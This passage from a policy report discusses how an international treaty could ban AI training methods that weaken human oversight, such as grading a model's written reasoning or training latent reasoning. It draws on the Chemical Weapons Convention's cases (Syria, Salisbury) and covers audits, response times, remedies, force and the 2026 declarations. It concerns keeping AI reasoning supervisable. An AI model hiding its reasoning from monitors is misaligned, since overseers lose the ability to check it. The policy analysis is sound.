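The auditors could still become the first stage of an inspection system, because they could gain experience examining frontier models under confidentiality rules that the companies accept. Two bodies already share nuclear inspections in the European Union. Euratom inspects civilian nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency coordinates its own inspections with Euratom's but draws its own conclusions. An AI inspectorate could similarly use national auditors for most visits and repeat a random sample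 of their checks. China would need auditors with equivalent powers, and each side would want evidence that the other's auditors were independent of both the government and the companies.

The six companies could begin testing this arrangement without waiting for a treaty. They could ask their auditors to determine, for each large training run, how many hidden steps the model can take, whether models send each other internal numbers, and what text the graders receive. The auditors should run the grading code themselves to check the text, since Anthropic's experience shows that a company's own staff may not know what the graders receive.

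## Responding to violations and bringing in the main AI powers

When one state has shown that another broke the chemical or biological weapons treaty, the other members have usually acted late or not at all. An AI treaty most needs the United States and China to take part, but they would also be the hardest members to punish.

### Syria's penalty under the chemical treaty

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out the treaty's penalties. If a state ignores the Executive Council's request to correct a violation, the conference of all members can suspend that state's rights under the treaty. For violations that seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures, though no member has to adopt them. The conference must report especially grave cases to the UN General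 Assembly and Security Council. It can't expel a member, according to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*.

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the CWC within weeks. On 27 September the Security Council resolved to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and military force, if Syria did not comply. The dates below come mainly from the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Syrian Chemical Weapons Activity, 2012-2022*.

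| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | Reports emerge of new attacks with chlorine bombs |
| August 2016 | UN and OPCW investigators find the Syrian government responsible for attacks in 2014 and 2015 |
| 28 February 2017 | Russia and China veto sanctions in the Security Council |
| 24–30 March 2017 | Syrian aircraft drop sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah |
| 4 April 2017 | Sarin kills dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun |
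| November 2017 | Russian vetoes end the joint investigation |
| June 2018 | OPCW members authorise the organisation to identify attackers itself |
| 8 April 2020 | The OPCW's new team attributes the Ltamenah attacks to the Syrian air force |
| 9 July 2020 | The Executive Council gives Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons |
| 21 April 2021 | The conference suspends Syria's voting rights |

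The vetoed sanctions were modest. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that they would have applied to 21 people, organisations and companies, and banned the supply of helicopters to the Syrian government.

Syria was the first OPCW member to lose its rights. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, as Quinn and Masterson report in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (2021). The decision required two thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. If abstentions had counted, it would have narrowly failed, with 87 of 136 votes.

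The penalty was light. Under the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation, but it could still attend meetings and remained bound by all its obligations. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic", though it signalled that other states would not accept such attacks.

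Some governments responded much faster by acting outside the treaty. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base two days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, more than six months before investigators formally blamed Syria. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites six days after a chemical attack in Douma. The first strike did not end the use of chemical weapons. A UN commission found that the Syrian government used chlorine four more times between January and July 2018.

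The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 finally changed Syria's behaviour. The new government opened sites and records to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria corrected its declaration in June.

The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure the Council had demanded before regaining its rights. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of 26 outstanding issues were still unresolved on 29 June 2026. But the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) had already let the Council restore the rights on the basis of progress so far, while stating that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July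 2026. An AI treaty could avoid such improvisation by setting stages for lifting a penalty, so that a government that starts cooperating gets some relief before it has fixed everything.

### Salisbury and complaints against great powers

The Salisbury poisoning of March 2018 shows how little the OPCW can do to a major power. Within six weeks, the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but had no mandate to say who used it. Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers, but Russia refuses to extradite them. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and the United States imposed sanctions. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the operation, which Russia denies.

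The OPCW's members added the Novichok agents to the schedules but did not penalise Russia. Quinn and Masterson report that 58 members issued a joint statement condemning the 2020 attack on Alexei Navalny, but the organisation again imposed no penalty.

The BWC has no conference that can suspend a member's rights. A state that suspects a violation can ask for a consultative meeting under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Each of the council's five permanent members can veto any investigation, including one into its own conduct.

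Cuba was the first to request a formal consultative meeting, in 1997. It accused the United States of using an aircraft to spread a crop-damaging insect over Cuba in October 1996. The United States said the pilot had only released smoke to signal the plane's position. Delegates met in Geneva in August 1997, and in December the chairman reported that they could not reach a firm conclusion because the subject was technically complex and because of the time that had passed.

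Russia used both procedures in 2022, when it accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. A consultative meeting in September ended without agreement. Russia then made the first complaint under Article VI and proposed that the Security Council set up a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments doubted the accusation, but good evidence would not have changed the outcome, because the United States had a veto.

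If an AI treaty referred violations to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves, because both are permanent members. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues creates a similar problem. Its first executive council would consist of these two countries and would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

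But the draft also requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve larger training runs in advance. This is a better use of a veto for a method ban, because either country's inspectors can stop a suspicious run without winning a vote.

### How quickly a response would have to come

The OPCW issued its finding 1,111 days after the first Ltamenah attack, and the penalty came 378 days after that. In 378 days, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could complete about 130 training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each. Copying a finished one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

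Algorithms would also improve during the delay. If they improved at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues assume, training the same model after 1,489 days would take about a ninetieth of the computing. A developer that was too small to violate the ban at the start might then be able to do so easily.

A simple calculation shows why delay matters for deterrence. Suppose a violator gains g a year from a banned method and keeps gaining for T years until other states respond. If p is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss the response inflicts, cheating doesn't pay when:

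g × T < p × L

If a violator gains $1 billion a year and has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, a response after four years would have to cost it more than $8 billion, but a response after five weeks only about $200 million. The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because a violator who is never caught keeps gaining.

A response within weeks would require the treaty to set the first steps in advance. For example, a state might have 72 hours to explain a suspicious run and ten days to provide the training record. If it did neither, the run would have to stop without a vote.

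### Remedies for a banned training run

Most violators would probably be companies, at least in countries with a large private AI industry. The CWC requires its members to make violations a crime at home, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would have each country punish researchers who break its rules. Other states would need to respond only if a country's government failed to act against a violation or was behind it.

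Halting a run is the best remedy while training is underway. The draft would require a country that discovers a run above the limits to report and halt it. A mistaken halt does limited harm because engineers can resume from the last saved copy. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a week's pause would cost the owner of 10,000 chips about $3.4 million. If the treaty promised compensation for mistakes, inspectors could therefore order a halt on fairly weak evidence.

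Deleting the weights is the obvious remedy after training has ended, and American regulators have already used it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. The commission relied mainly on the company's word, backed by penalties for lying. This works less well between states, because a government that wants to keep a copy can hide it. Inspectors could still check that the company no longer sells the model. They would also have to look for models trained on its outputs, since deleting the original would not affect them.

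Retraining a model by a permitted method restores what the ban is meant to protect, and the compute required depends on the violation. A model that relies on latent reasoning would usually have to be retrained from scratch. If a company had graded its model's written reasoning, it might only have to repeat the reinforcement learning. If that stage used the last tenth of a 10<sup>24</sup>-FLOP run, the company could return to the copy saved just before it and repeat the stage on 10,000 H100s in about seven hours. This is possible only if the company kept that copy, so honest developers have their own reason to keep a training record.

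The treaty should not demand all of this for accidents like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. If a company reported an accident promptly and honestly, testing the model and correcting the error in the next model would be enough. If the grading was deliberate, the company should have to withdraw the model.

Halting and retraining only return a violator to where it should have been, so deterrence requires a further penalty. Taking away computing power would suit an AI treaty better than taking away a vote. If inspectors switched off and sealed 10,000 H100s for six months, the owner would lose about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 60 times as many as a 10<sup>24</sup>-FLOP training run uses. But inspectors would need the host government's help to do this.

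Members can impose trade restrictions without the violator's cooperation. They could refuse to buy services based on a model without a valid training record, and could stop selling chips or chipmaking equipment to the country responsible. These measures would hurt a small country badly, but would be less effective between the United States and China, which already restrict each other's access to important technology and would each have ways to retaliate.

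### The case for force and the objections

For the worst violations, the draft by Scher and colleagues would let countries go beyond trade restrictions. They would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that if a country outside the agreement created even one superintelligence, the danger would be comparable to that of a large nuclear war. Under the draft, countries would also assume that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, so they would not have to prove intent.

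Someone who accepts that estimate of the danger has a serious argument for force. A government determined to build superintelligence would ignore a lost vote and might accept years of sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI chips are left intact, other countries could have little time to stop a violator. If states destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using safe AI, and they think strong verification and political will could make up for the shorter warning.

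The main objection is that bombing a data centre in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. The UN Charter also forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission, which any permanent member could veto. Cyberattacks would be less likely to start a war, but could damage systems that have nothing to do with AI.

Force may also fail to achieve its aim. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger, secret effort to build nuclear weapons. Destroying a data centre would have even less lasting effect if the owner had already copied the model elsewhere. And the attackers might be wrong about what the chips were doing, as the United States may have been about the Al-Shifa factory.

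These objections rule out using force to enforce a method ban. A model with latent reasoning may be harder to supervise, but it is not necessarily superintelligent, and nobody should risk a war over how a company graded a chain of thought. Allowing force would also make governments less willing to sign a narrow treaty. If they wanted a separate agreement to prevent superintelligence, they could address the use of force in that agreement.

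### Who has signed what

By early December 2026, governments and companies had issued several declarations about controlling advanced AI. None of them would ban a training method.

| Declaration | United States or China? | Training methods? | Verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Neither | No | Proposes an institution that could "enable verification" |
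| White House Accord, 29 September | US government and six US companies | No rule reported | Audits of the companies |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Neither government, but some US companies | Perhaps, under general safety standards | Evaluation by independent third parties |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, 23 November | Addressed to all countries | No rule reported | Calls for independent oversight |
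| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, 30 November | Britain will seek support in the G20, which includes both | No ban reported, but requires human control | Calls for independent checks |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the September declaration, comes closest to seeking treaty verification. It calls for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so the institution would need a broader mandate to check how developers trained it.

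According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), leaders or ministers from 21 countries signed the call, along with the president of the European Commission. Countries that had not signed when it was published included the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. The signatories do have some influence over AI. For example, the chip-equipment maker ASML is based in the Netherlands. But the Dutch government would find it hard to use that advantage against the United States, its most important military ally.

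President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence eight days later. The six American companies that later promised to hire external auditors signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's name for AI in general. The commitments are voluntary, but the White House is considering giving them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). A legal duty to let auditors see grading code would help prepare for a treaty, even though no foreign government has a role in the accord.

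Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), promises a common framework for evaluating advanced models and compliance with safety standards "across the model lifecycle". That phrase could include training, so a national authority could use it to justify a rule on training methods. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

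Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. That is very short for a detailed treaty, since negotiators needed more than a decade for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It might be enough for a political statement or a short agreement on a single practice.

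Britain's proposal is the closest in subject to the calls for limits on recursive self-improvement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he wants the Manchester Compact to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, so it can present the proposal to American and Chinese leaders together. However, the G20 works by consensus, and its statements are not binding.

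### Whether rivalry rules out a ban

People who expect rivalry to prevent any ban can point to the lack of signatures. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that in September the heads of leading American companies called for slower development. It lists competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from Trump as obstacles, and says the White House doesn't want to lose the American lead over China. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. They also expected each to suspect the other of hiding chips.

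A method ban is particularly vulnerable to suspicions of cheating. If latent reasoning made training ten times as efficient, a government that complied while its rival cheated could fall far behind. It would also have to reveal some of its best methods to prove its own compliance. Even a government that wanted the ban might refuse it on those terms. The usual response to a proven violation is to leave the treaty, but both sides would then build the models that the ban was supposed to prevent.

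The first argument for a narrow ban is that rivals have made such agreements before, such as the 1963 nuclear test ban. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment has no verification, but it shows that both governments could accept at least one limit on AI.

ABC News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranks possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles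 but left each side able to deter the other.

The comparison with missiles is only partly convincing, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot measure how quickly AI is improving itself. Amodei also leads a company that could benefit if its competitors slowed down. But the argument about relative advantage is sound, because a limit that slows both sides equally does not change who is ahead, provided each can see the other complying.

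A ban on grading models' written reasoning would demand less of governments than a speed limit on AI development. Developers would give up little by complying, and each government benefits from being able to read its own models' reasoning, whatever its rival does. Governments would therefore have little incentive to cheat, and penalties would not have to be severe. This benefit doesn't guarantee compliance, however. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after other countries had given theirs up as having little military value. The same argument applies to a ban on latent reasoning only while readable reasoning remains nearly as efficient.

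The United States and China could make such an agreement before other countries joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if these two alone halted development, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years, so they would have roughly that long to bring in everyone else. They could use trade restrictions, as the CWC does. Since 2000 it has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the prospect of losing sales led American chemical companies to lobby for ratification in 1997. An AI treaty could similarly reserve the newest chips for countries that accept its inspections.
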